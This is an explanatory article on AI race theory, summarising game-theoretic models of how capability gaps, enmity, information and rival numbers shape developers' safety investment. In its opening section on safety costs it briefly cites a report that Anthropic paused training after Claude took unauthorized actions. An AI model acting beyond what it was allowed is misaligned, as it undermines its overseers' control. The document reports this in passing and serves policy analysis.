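# Unequal development speeds and safety investment in an AI race

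## The race, the gap and the cost of safety

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states each try to be first to build or use an AI system more capable than any before it. The competitors are seldom equally advanced. The one with the most capable system at a given time is the leader, the others are laggards, and the difference in capability is the gap. Each competitor also chooses its safety investment, which is the money, computing power or time it spends on lowering the chance of disaster rather than on moving faster. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers disagree about how being ahead or behind changes that choice. The disagreement also matters for agreements between competitors, because a laggard that accepts a common speed limit may also be accepting its place behind the leader.

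### What safety costs

A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities and fixes the faults it finds releases the model later than one that skips the tests. According to OpenAI's August 2026 post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned training run while it tested smaller ones. Safety work can also take staff away from product development. Anthropic, a rival developer, moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

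Computing power is easier to put into a formula. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats a developer's chips as one stock divided among serving customers, training stronger models and doing safety research. In its illustrative scenario, a developer at full speed puts half its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Halving the capability share lengthens this to 22.1 months, far less than double, because the stock of chips keeps growing and the slower developer reaches the later stages with more of them. A developer may thus be able to take many chips off capability research and lose only a few months, though whether that delay matters depends on how close the nearest rival is.

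Some safety work also improves the product, since a model that behaves reliably is a better one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on quality, so fierce competition should encourage it for many kinds of accident. The same paper finds that forward-looking research on rare catastrophes is neglected. One reason, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is that companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed, hard to trace or borne by third parties. Speed and safety therefore conflict most over precautions that customers neither notice nor pay for.

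### Why the prize matters

A four-month delay matters little if the second developer to finish earns nearly as much as the first. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the prize for finishing a race from the smaller benefits that developers collect along the way. Speed is almost all that matters when the finish is near and the prize is large, but the smaller benefits outweigh the prize when the finish is far off. In one of the paper's settings, a careful developer needs 100 rounds to finish, while a careless one moves one and a half times as fast and needs about 67.

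Speed also has to change who wins. Decisiveness is how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning, so the same cut in safety is more tempting when decisiveness is higher. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) defines performance as capability minus safety, following the first formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Suppose that two equally capable rivals start with the same level of safety, on a scale from 0 to 1, and one of them lowers its level by 0.1. Under the 2023 paper's rule, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to about 52 percent if decisiveness is 1, to 73 percent if it is 10, and to 99 percent if it is 50.

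If the other rival does the same, both are back at 50 percent, with less safety than before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a collective action problem, in which all companies invest less in safety than they would prefer while their relative positions stay much the same. This outcome can be an equilibrium, meaning that no actor gains by changing only its own choice, even though every actor may be worse off than if they all changed together. There can also be more than one equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that at intermediate levels of danger the same two firms can settle into racing or into pacing, which means deliberately developing below full speed so that safety work can keep up.

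### Four ways to be unequal

One developer can be "ahead" of another in present capability, rate of progress, resources or skill at safety work. A developer can be ahead in some of these and behind in others. For example, it may be less capable now but progressing faster.

In this invented example, all speeds are constant. The leader has 100 units of capability and gains 4 a month, so it will reach the finish line at 140 in 10 months. Its rival has 70 units. The table compares a rival that gains 6 units a month with one that gains 3. Raw lead is the time since the leader was at the rival's current level, and catch-up time is how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current level.

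| | Laggard gains 6 a month | Laggard gains 3 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Gap today | 30 units | 30 units |
| Leader's raw lead | 7.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Catch-up time | 5 months | 10 months |
| Laggard reaches the finish after | 11.7 months | 23.3 months |
| Delay the leader can afford | 1.7 months | 13.3 months |

The gap and the raw lead are the same in both columns, but the leader can spend more than a year on safety against the slow laggard and less than two months against the fast one. If the finish line were at 180 units, the fast laggard would reach it in 18.3 months and the leader in 20, even if the leader spent no time on safety.

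A laggard progresses through its own research and through diffusion, which is learning from what the leader developed first. Diffusion slows as the laggard closes in, because less remains to be learned from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) therefore calculates that a laggard six months behind would take 12 months to catch up, even though 81 percent of its initial progress comes from diffusion. If the same laggard started six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. These figures come from a scenario and have not been measured, but they show why a lead in months is a poor guide to safety unless the laggard's resources are also known.

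How much a given delay reduces risk depends on the developer's skill at safety work. The hazard is the rate at which disaster occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to about an 11 percent chance of disaster over a year. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research cuts the leader's hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been. The same year would cut the laggard's hazard only to about 60 percent, because Gan assumes the laggard learns half as fast. That assumption could be wrong for a particular laggard, since a developer can be behind in capability and still be good at safety. A developer that slows down also spends more months with a system that is already dangerous, so it gains only if it learns enough in those months to outweigh the longer exposure.

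### Private risk and shared risk

A private risk falls only on the actor who takes it, as when a firm loses its investment by rushing out a product that fails, while a shared risk falls on everyone, including careful actors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the risk is shared, because a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

The difference matters most for a laggard with little to lose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. A laggard has a 5 percent chance of winning. By cutting safety it can double that chance, at a 20 percent risk of a setback that wipes out whatever it wins. Its expected payoff is 5 if it stays cautious and 8 if it cuts safety, so it cuts safety. A leader with a 95 percent chance of winning would lose 19 of its expected 95 to the same risk, and no improvement in its odds could make up for that loss.

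If a disaster would hit both sides, and the laggard keeps something worth 80 when the leader wins safely (its citizens are alive, for example, and can trade with the winner), then caution is worth 81 to the laggard and the gamble 65.6. The laggard holds back because a disaster would destroy what it could have kept in defeat. If defeat is worth nothing to the laggard, the gamble is again the better choice, by the same 8 to 5, but a disaster would now hit the leader too.

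How much the laggard keeps when it loses depends on its enmity, which is how much worse an actor finds a rival's safe victory than its own. Armstrong and colleagues value an actor's own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus enmity. The laggard that keeps 80 out of 100 therefore has an enmity of 0.2. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, so the shared risk no longer restrains the laggard.

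In Gan's account of competing laboratories, each developer bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, so with three equal laboratories, each takes only a third of that danger into account. Models differ on whether a laggard adds danger while it is still behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety, so a laggard that hurries adds no danger until it takes the lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the laggard's own systems can also cause a catastrophe, and its haste can undo part of what a careful leader achieves.

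### What being ahead or behind might do

A laggard may cut back on safety to catch up, because it can stop testing immediately but cannot quickly acquire more talent or chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found lagging behind a rival unacceptable. A laggard that is far behind may instead reduce its effort or give up because winning has become unlikely. Economists call this the discouragement effect and have studied it since the 1980s in models of patent races, where firms compete to make an invention first.

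Both predictions may hold, for different laggards. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, conclude from a model of rival states that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up, whereas a highly hostile one that is closer to the leader's capability cuts corners on safety. If that is right, researchers need to find how far behind a laggard must be before it gives up instead of gambling. They also need more than spending figures, because laggards that quit and laggards that gamble both spend less on safety, but only those that gamble make a disaster more likely.

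The leader, too, has reasons both to invest in safety and to hurry. It can use its lead to test its systems and still finish first. But slowing down shrinks the lead, and the leader rarely knows how fast the laggard is moving or what it holds in reserve. A leader that thinks its rival is careless also has a safety reason to hurry, because each month of delay makes the rival more likely to build the decisive system. The strength of that reason depends on whether the leader's view of the laggard is accurate, and a leader that wants to race has a motive to believe its rival is careless.

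### What each kind of evidence can show

Much of the evidence is theoretical because, as Han and colleagues note, data on the AI race are hard to come by. A model shows what follows from its assumptions, e.g. that a laggard with a certain enmity would gamble at a certain gap, but not whether any government or company has that enmity. This is true whether each developer chooses once, the lead changes over time, or many developers copy whoever is doing well. Simulations use specific times and probabilities, but these are often based on judgment. For example, Gan took the full-speed scenario's 18 months and 75 percent probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

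Experiments record what people do, and an experimenter who varies one condition at a time can identify a cause. However, the participants are usually individuals playing for modest sums, and they may be putting only themselves at risk. In Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for example, unsafe choices raised only the participant's own risk of a setback. The experimenters set the level of risk, but the players' positions resulted from their earlier moves, so any link between position and unsafe play is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment usually provides.

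Sport, finance and aviation offer long records of competitors with money, careers or lives at stake, but few of those competitions carry a danger that could end them for everyone. The conduct of AI developers is more direct evidence, but there are few developers and outsiders see mainly what they choose to disclose. If a developer pauses after an incident, outsiders still can't tell what it would have done with a rival closer behind. Past agreements, such as those on nuclear arms and ozone-depleting chemicals, show that rivals can accept limits under real pressure. Each relied on terms that the parties could check, as Gan notes, and it is uncertain how well anyone could check a limit on AI research.

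## Models in which each developer chooses once

In the simplest models of a race, each developer chooses once how safe to make its system, without seeing its rival's choice. Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model works this way, and a few lines of algebra show how the gap between developers limits how safe the leader makes its system. Later researchers have relaxed the model's assumptions one at a time.

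### How a laggard limits the leader's safety

Each developer starts with a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning no chance of disaster. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the developer with the higher score wins. Only the winner builds its system, so the winner's safety level is the probability that the race ends without a disaster. A developer that leads by 0.4 in capability could therefore choose a safety level of 0.4 and still tie with a rival that took no precautions.

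Let D be the capability gap and e the enmity, so that a developer values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e. Suppose that each developer knows the other's capability. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the laggard's expected payoff is (1 − e) × s. To win instead, the laggard must set its own safety more than D below the leader's, for an expected payoff of just under s − D. Overtaking gives the laggard a higher expected payoff only if s − D > (1 − e) × s, or equivalently, s > D / e.

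The leader can thus deter the laggard from undercutting it by keeping its safety at or below D / e. If the gap D is at least as large as the enmity e, the leader can choose full safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leader but do not state the laggard's level, which follows from the leader's incentives. A leader whose score was well ahead would choose more safety, so it ends up only very slightly ahead. The laggard's safety is then D lower than the leader's.

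With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, the laggard chooses 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With a gap of 0.4, they choose 0.8 and 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent.

The laggard loses both races, but without it the leader would have chosen full safety. Suppose the leader with the gap of 0.1 chose a safety of 0.5. The laggard could then win with a safety just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.25 it would get if the leader won. The leader prevents this by lowering its safety to 0.2, where the laggard gets 0.1 whether it overtakes or not. A loser's low safety harms nobody in this model, so the laggard has no reason not to be ready to undercut the leader. But the threat leaves both developers worse off. If the laggard could promise never to overtake, the leader would choose full safety and the laggard's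 payoff would rise from 0.1 to 0.5.

These rules also allow more dangerous equilibria. With the gap of 0.1, a leader with safety 0.1 and a laggard with safety 0 are in equilibrium, and so is every safer pair with the same 0.1 difference, up to the pair above. Armstrong and colleagues pick the safest pair because the laggard then has no interest in cutting its safety to compete, but that is equally true of the other pairs. A better reason is the ratchet they describe elsewhere in the paper, in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the other. If both start at full safety, the laggard stops undercutting as soon as the leader has come down to D / e, so the race never reaches the more dangerous pairs. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a second reason by proving that if luck plays any part in who wins, there is only one equilibrium, which approaches the same safest pair as the role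 of luck shrinks to zero.

Because the leader's safety depends on the ratio of gap to enmity, halving the enmity does as much good as doubling the gap. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies this to a pledge by AI firms to donate a share of any extremely large profits. Suppose the winner gives away half, and both firms value a donated dollar 80 percent as much as a dollar of their own profit. Under the paper's formula, an enmity of 0.5 then falls to about 0.28. At a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.36, and its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.32 despite the donation. A leader with a gap above 0.5 would lose by joining, since it already chooses full safety without the pledge, which would reduce the value of its prize by a tenth. The pledge also works only if the winner honors it, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that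 a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compare three states of knowledge. In the first, no developer knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this situation, knowing their resources but not how hard the problem was. In the second, each developer knows only its own capability. In the third, every developer knows all the capabilities, as in the calculation above.

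Learning a rival's capability can lead a developer to choose more safety or less. A developer with a capability of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety of 0.4 when it knows only its own capability. It lowers its safety to 0.2 if it learns that its rival's capability is 0.5, but chooses full safety if it learns that its rival's capability is 0.1.

To find which effect is stronger on average, Armstrong and colleagues let chance set the capabilities, with every value between 0 and some maximum equally likely. A higher maximum means that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less. For two developers, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

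| What each developer knows | Enmity 0.5, maximum 0.5 | Enmity 0.5, maximum 2 | Enmity 1, maximum 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 78% | 19% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 23% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every column, but in the first column knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own. The paper's abstract says that danger increases the more the teams know, though the body of the paper acknowledges this exception when enmity and the maximum are both low. When developers know only their own capability, the weak ones take large risks, and a weak developer wins only if its rival is also weak. When they know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Both situations become rarer as the maximum rises, but two weak developers become rare faster than two close ones, so knowing both capabilities eventually becomes more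 dangerous than knowing only one's own.

### When luck can decide the race

In the 2013 model, even a tiny advantage wins the race, so two equally capable developers who know they are equal take no precautions. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a higher score only improves a developer's odds of winning, and improves them more when decisiveness is higher. The model's payoffs imply that two equal rivals choose a safety level of 2 / (decisiveness × enmity), capped at 1, which is full safety. With an enmity of 0.5, they choose full safety when decisiveness is 4 or less, 0.4 when it is 10, and 0.08 when it is 50.

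The next table shows the solutions to their model for an enmity of 0.5 and the two gaps used earlier. In the last two rows, the developer with the higher score always wins, as in the 2013 model.

| Decisiveness | Gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 55% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 71% | 6% |
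| 10 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 60% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 80% | 29% |
| Unlimited | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 100% | 20% |

Luck improves safety most when the rivals are close, because a small cut in safety no longer guarantees victory. When the gap is wide, the effect is mixed. At a decisiveness of 10, the leader is slightly less careful than in the 2013 model, and the laggard, which is even less careful, wins one race in five. A wider gap makes the race safer at every level of decisiveness in the table, by 60 percentage points when the higher score always wins but by only 13 at a decisiveness of 5.

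Luck also changes how information affects safety. When both capabilities are known and the race is close, both developers see that cutting corners helps them less as luck grows, and they quickly become more careful. A developer that knows only that it is weak responds more slowly, because it still expects to be behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that full knowledge is safer than private knowledge in less decisive races and more dangerous in highly decisive ones. They conclude that openness about capabilities helps early in a race, while progress is uncertain, and that secrecy is safer near the end.

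In their simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, the switch comes at a decisiveness of 6. With the same enmity and capability, the 2013 formulas put the chance of disaster at about 49 percent under either kind of knowledge. The threshold of 6 should not be applied to other races, because the simulation starts from a case where the two kinds of knowledge are almost equally dangerous. The journal article also prints a condition for when full knowledge is more dangerous in a perfectly decisive race, but it cubes a term that the 2013 formulas square. For an enmity of 0.5, the printed condition puts the switch at a maximum capability of 2.42, instead of the 1.67 given by the 2013 formulas.

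Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of information with races between states. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief. The United States hurried to build its own, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, years after it knew how far ahead it was, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a known wide gap calms a race. Their example of a close race fits better. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the US government learned that its rival was further along than it had thought. It sped up its own delayed programme and reached orbit four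 months later. Both cases are mainly evidence of haste, and neither measures how much safety anyone gave up.

Decisiveness is harder still to observe. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how sure people were of progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing on fission. By 1942 the US government could forecast the remaining work fairly accurately and greatly increased its spending. But decisiveness concerns only whether skipping a safety calculation would put a government ahead of Germany, and a government can be sure that a bomb is feasible without knowing that.

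In an online summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also note that AI companies at the time regularly published their capabilities results and still invested in safety, contrary to the 2013 model's prediction. An uncertain path to advanced AI would explain this, but low enmity or safety work that improves the product would explain it equally well.

### When the loser can also cause the disaster

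A developer that loses the race may still have run dangerous tests before anyone won. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the two developers' safety levels. The loser's weight ranges from zero, as in the 2013 model, to one half.

Giving the loser weight makes both developers less willing to give up performance for safety. Each still bears the full loss of performance from its own precautions, but if it wins, part of the result now depends on its rival. When neither developer knows its own or its rival's capability, equal weights reduce the safety they choose by 45 percent at an enmity of 0.9 and by 25 percent at an enmity of 0.5 (unless their incentives were more than strong enough for them to choose full safety). But a weak developer with an enmity below 1 now has a reason to be careful even if it expects to lose, because its carelessness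 could make the rival's otherwise safe victory unsafe. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger, so the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight grows.

They also find that the most dangerous developer is no longer the weakest one. When developers know only their own capability, the fairly capable ones take the greatest risks, and they are also more likely to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore argue that if losers can cause a disaster, policymakers should pay more attention to the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. Weak developers already have a new reason for caution, while safety is declining among the strong ones.

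The recommendation depends heavily on the weighted average, in which a careful leader makes up for a careless laggard. If the leader's safety is 1, the laggard's is 0.2 and the weights are equal, overall safety is 0.6. But if either system could cause the disaster independently, the chance of avoiding it would be 1 × 0.2, or 0.2. The leader, already at 1, could not raise that chance, so a government with safety knowledge to share would do better to give it to the laggard.

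### When cheaper safety pays for speed

For shared safety knowledge to reduce risk, developers must also use it to become safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a case in which researchers make a breakthrough in AI safety and communicate it to every relevant company, but the systems that companies deploy several years later are as risky as before. The web app explores a model from the 2022 working paper *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, by Robert Trager and four co-authors.

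A developer that benefits from such a breakthrough can become safer with the same effort or faster with the same level of safety. The 2013 model, though simpler than the one by Trager and his co-authors, shows when competition leads to the second choice. Suppose the leader is again at 0.2 and the laggard at 0.1, and a new technique gives both 0.05 of safety without lowering their scores. The laggard has the same reasons for undercutting as before, so the leader still cannot go above 0.2 in total. Each developer cuts its own contribution to safety by 0.05 and puts the freed effort into its score. Both become faster, neither gains on the other, and the chance of disaster is still 80 percent.

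If the free technique provides more safety than the laggard would have chosen, it instead works as a minimum standard. If it provides 0.3, for example, the laggard cannot go below 0.3, and the leader can choose 0.4 without being overtaken. A breakthrough that reduces how much each unit of safety slows a developer can also raise safety. If it halves the slowdown, the same gap allows twice as much safety, so the leader goes from 0.2 to 0.4 and the laggard from 0.1 to 0.2. Two exactly equal rivals in a perfectly decisive race still choose zero. In this model, developers convert safety research into speed when it gives them precautions they would have taken anyway.

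This model assumes a constant tradeoff between safety and performance. Trager and his co-authors let the tradeoff vary and found, as Emery-Xu and colleagues report, that states choose more safety when it is more concave, meaning that the first precautions reduce performance only a little and the last ones reduce it a great deal. But a state that dislikes risk will invest less in safety research if it doubts that the research works.

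This kind of offset can occur without rivalry. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single laboratory that benefits from outsiders' safety work. The laboratory may respond by doing less safety work of its own, which is crowding out, or by building a more capable and therefore riskier system, which is risk compensation in the strict sense. The calculation above includes only crowding out, because capability is fixed and affects the danger only through the race. Technical safety research alone may therefore not be enough, as *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes, although it can still reduce risk in other ways.

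### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In the 2013 model, adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. When teams know each other's capabilities, and enmity and maximum capability are both 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent, because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Extra teams then make it less likely that a weak team wins by taking large risks.

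In that model, each extra team brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead holds total resources fixed as the number of firms grows. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

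There is also a critical number of firms, above which they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Below that number, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. According to an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the other firms, and that there is a 60 percent chance of a catastrophe, which gives every firm a payoff of −100. The winner's expected payoff is −20, which is worse than if nobody raced but better than the −60 a firm expects if it stays out while others race.

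*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a more extreme version, in which the catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way. The catastrophe therefore cancels out of the decision about timing and deters nobody, however large it is. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a laggard makes the disaster more likely by overtaking, which deters it from trying when the gap is wide.

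Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that its effect on the danger changes sign at the critical number of firms. According to the Harris School's account, extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms then have enough for both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between two or three firms more dangerous, even while slowing it down. These results concern the number of firms and the resources each one has, so they do not show that helping only the laggard would make a race safer. In the 2013 model, helping only the laggard would make the race more dangerous by narrowing the gap.

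### When one side commits first

All the results so far from the 2013 model depend on both developers choosing at the same time. The table below keeps the model's payoffs, with a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, but has one developer choose first, publicly and irreversibly.

| Who commits first | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
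|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.1 | Leader | 80% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Leader | 1 | Just under 0.9 | Laggard | 10% | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Laggard | 1 | Above 0.9 | Leader | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |

When the lead is narrow, a leader that commits to full safety loses the race but is still better off, because the laggard can win by being only slightly less careful, with a safety of almost 0.9. With a gap of 0.4, the same commitment would give the leader a payoff of 0.3 instead of 0.8, so it would rather keep its lead and its safety of 0.8. At this enmity, the commitment helps the leader only if the gap is below 0.2. If the laggard commits first, it is in effect making the promise not to overtake, which removes the danger.

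Both developers gain if either one commits, but each would prefer the other to do it, so both may wait. The commitment must also be visible to the rival and impossible to undo, because a leader that could quietly lower its safety again would set the ratchet going. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar result for the firms in their model, according to the Harris School of Public Policy: if one company can convincingly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

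Other assumptions are harder to relax when each developer chooses only once. The models of both Armstrong and Emery-Xu fix capability and make entry compulsory, so a laggard can't learn from the leader, buy more chips or leave the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that most states have never started a nuclear weapons programme, which a model with compulsory entry can't explain. The models also omit the discouragement effect because entry is compulsory.

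The basic models also assume that both sides fear a disaster equally. When Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption, a state that fears disaster more than its rival does chooses less safety than it would against an equally fearful rival. They identify the more fearful states with democracies, based on research about military casualties, but it is uncertain whether that research applies to AI.

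Finally, a developer that chooses only once must do so before seeing how the race unfolds. The laggard has to decide how much risk to take while it is still behind, whereas some laggards in *Safety Not Guaranteed* hold back until they have caught up.

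## Models in which the lead changes over time

In a longer race, a developer can watch its rival and speed up, slow down or quit as the gap changes. Models of patent races explain when a laggard gives up. Newer models add the risk of disaster. In these models, the laggard may race at full speed, hold back or gamble, depending on assumptions that seem minor at first.

### When a laggard gives up

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a tiny head start can end a patent race almost as soon as it starts. In their simplest model, two firms choose only whether to keep researching. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with the time it has already spent on research, and research costs money throughout. One firm alone would expect a profit, but if two firms carried on to the end, both would expect a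 loss.

Suppose one firm starts a day earlier. The laggard quits immediately, even though it is almost as likely as the leader to make the discovery first, which is an extreme form of the discouragement effect. If both continued, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against a rival. From then on it would never quit, and the laggard, still short of that level, would expect a loss from continuing. Both firms foresee this, so the laggard gains nothing by trying to outlast the leader.

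A laggard has more reason to continue if it can leapfrog the leader and become the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Research may come in stages, so a lucky laggard can complete an early stage first. Or firms may see each other's progress only after a delay, which lets a laggard catch up before the leader reacts.

To illustrate the delay, suppose two firms are racing for a patent worth 100. In each period a firm can do nothing, advance one step at a cost of 8, or advance two steps at a cost of 20, without seeing what its rival is doing. The leader has one step left and the laggard two, and if they finish level, each wins half the time. If the leader always took one step, the laggard would pay 20 for an even chance of winning 100. If the leader always took two, the laggard would quit, and the leader would be paying for speed it didn't need. So in equilibrium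 both firms randomize. Under the paper's rules, the leader takes two steps 60 percent of the time, the laggard tries to catch up 24 percent of the time, and the laggard wins about one race in 20. A laggard two or more steps behind can't close the gap in one period, so it quits. As the delay shrinks to zero, a laggard that is only slightly behind quits too.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, find that the winner often behaves exactly as it would without a rival. In their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), progress depends partly on luck, and the leader makes more effort than the laggard, with efforts increasing as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, report the same pattern in a two-stage race. Laboratory evidence is mixed. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, observed the highest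 average effort among tied players. But in an experimental test of Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders did not invest more than laggards who were only moderately behind.

By themselves, these models don't cover safety. Effort in a patent race costs money but endangers nobody, and the main waste is that two firms pay for the same discovery. When the laggard quits, the leader slows to single steps because they are cheaper. It might use the extra time for testing, but the models include neither testing nor a reason to do it. They also can't distinguish a laggard that stops research from one that continues but skips its precautions.

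### Racing above a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh add danger to a race between two firms. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate between 0 and 1. The hazard is zero while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard is positive and stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold. Neither firm can raise the threshold, so a firm can invest in safety only by slowing down.

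Each firm earns continuous profits, which rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Its own capability matters more, so both firms gain when they advance together. Development costs nothing. A disaster matters to the firms only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to others.

They compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, the laggard races until it draws level, while the leader chooses when to start waiting for it. A leader exactly on the threshold can wait by advancing only as fast as the threshold does, and one above it waits by pausing. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, both keep pace with it.

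The laggard has good reasons to race even in the pacing pattern. It adds no danger while it is behind, its profits grow, and the leader stays restrained only if the laggard arrives soon.

### The two cutoffs

Which pattern can be an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give a race starting from the threshold the same value as the actual, changing hazard does.

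Let g be the speed of the threshold. A racing firm gains 1 − g more capability per unit of time than one that keeps to the threshold. Let α be the rate at which a unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits, and β the rate at which a unit of its rival's capability lowers them. The lower cutoff is (1 − g) × (α − β), which is how much faster each firm's profits grow if both race than if both keep to the threshold. The upper cutoff is (1 − g) × α, the extra profit growth a firm gets from its own speed alone. In the paper's main example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

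| Effective hazard in the example | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

Below the lower cutoff, faster growth is worth more to the firms than safety, even when both race. Between the cutoffs, both would be better off pacing together, but a firm whose rival will never slow down does best by racing. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

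Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the laggard has 0.10. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, the laggard catches up after 0.2 units of time, when both have reached 0.30. If the laggard then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety and must race again. Slowing down is then worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profits, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start, so the leader races.

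If the laggard would slow down once it was level, the same slowdown has a value of about 0.370 under the paper's formulas, and the leader slows. The same two firms can therefore end up in either pattern, depending on what the leader expects. In this example, the leader loses 1.5 percent of its value if it slows and the laggard keeps racing, but about 7 percent if it races when the laggard would have slowed. The leader should slow if it sees at least a 17 percent chance that the laggard will do the same.

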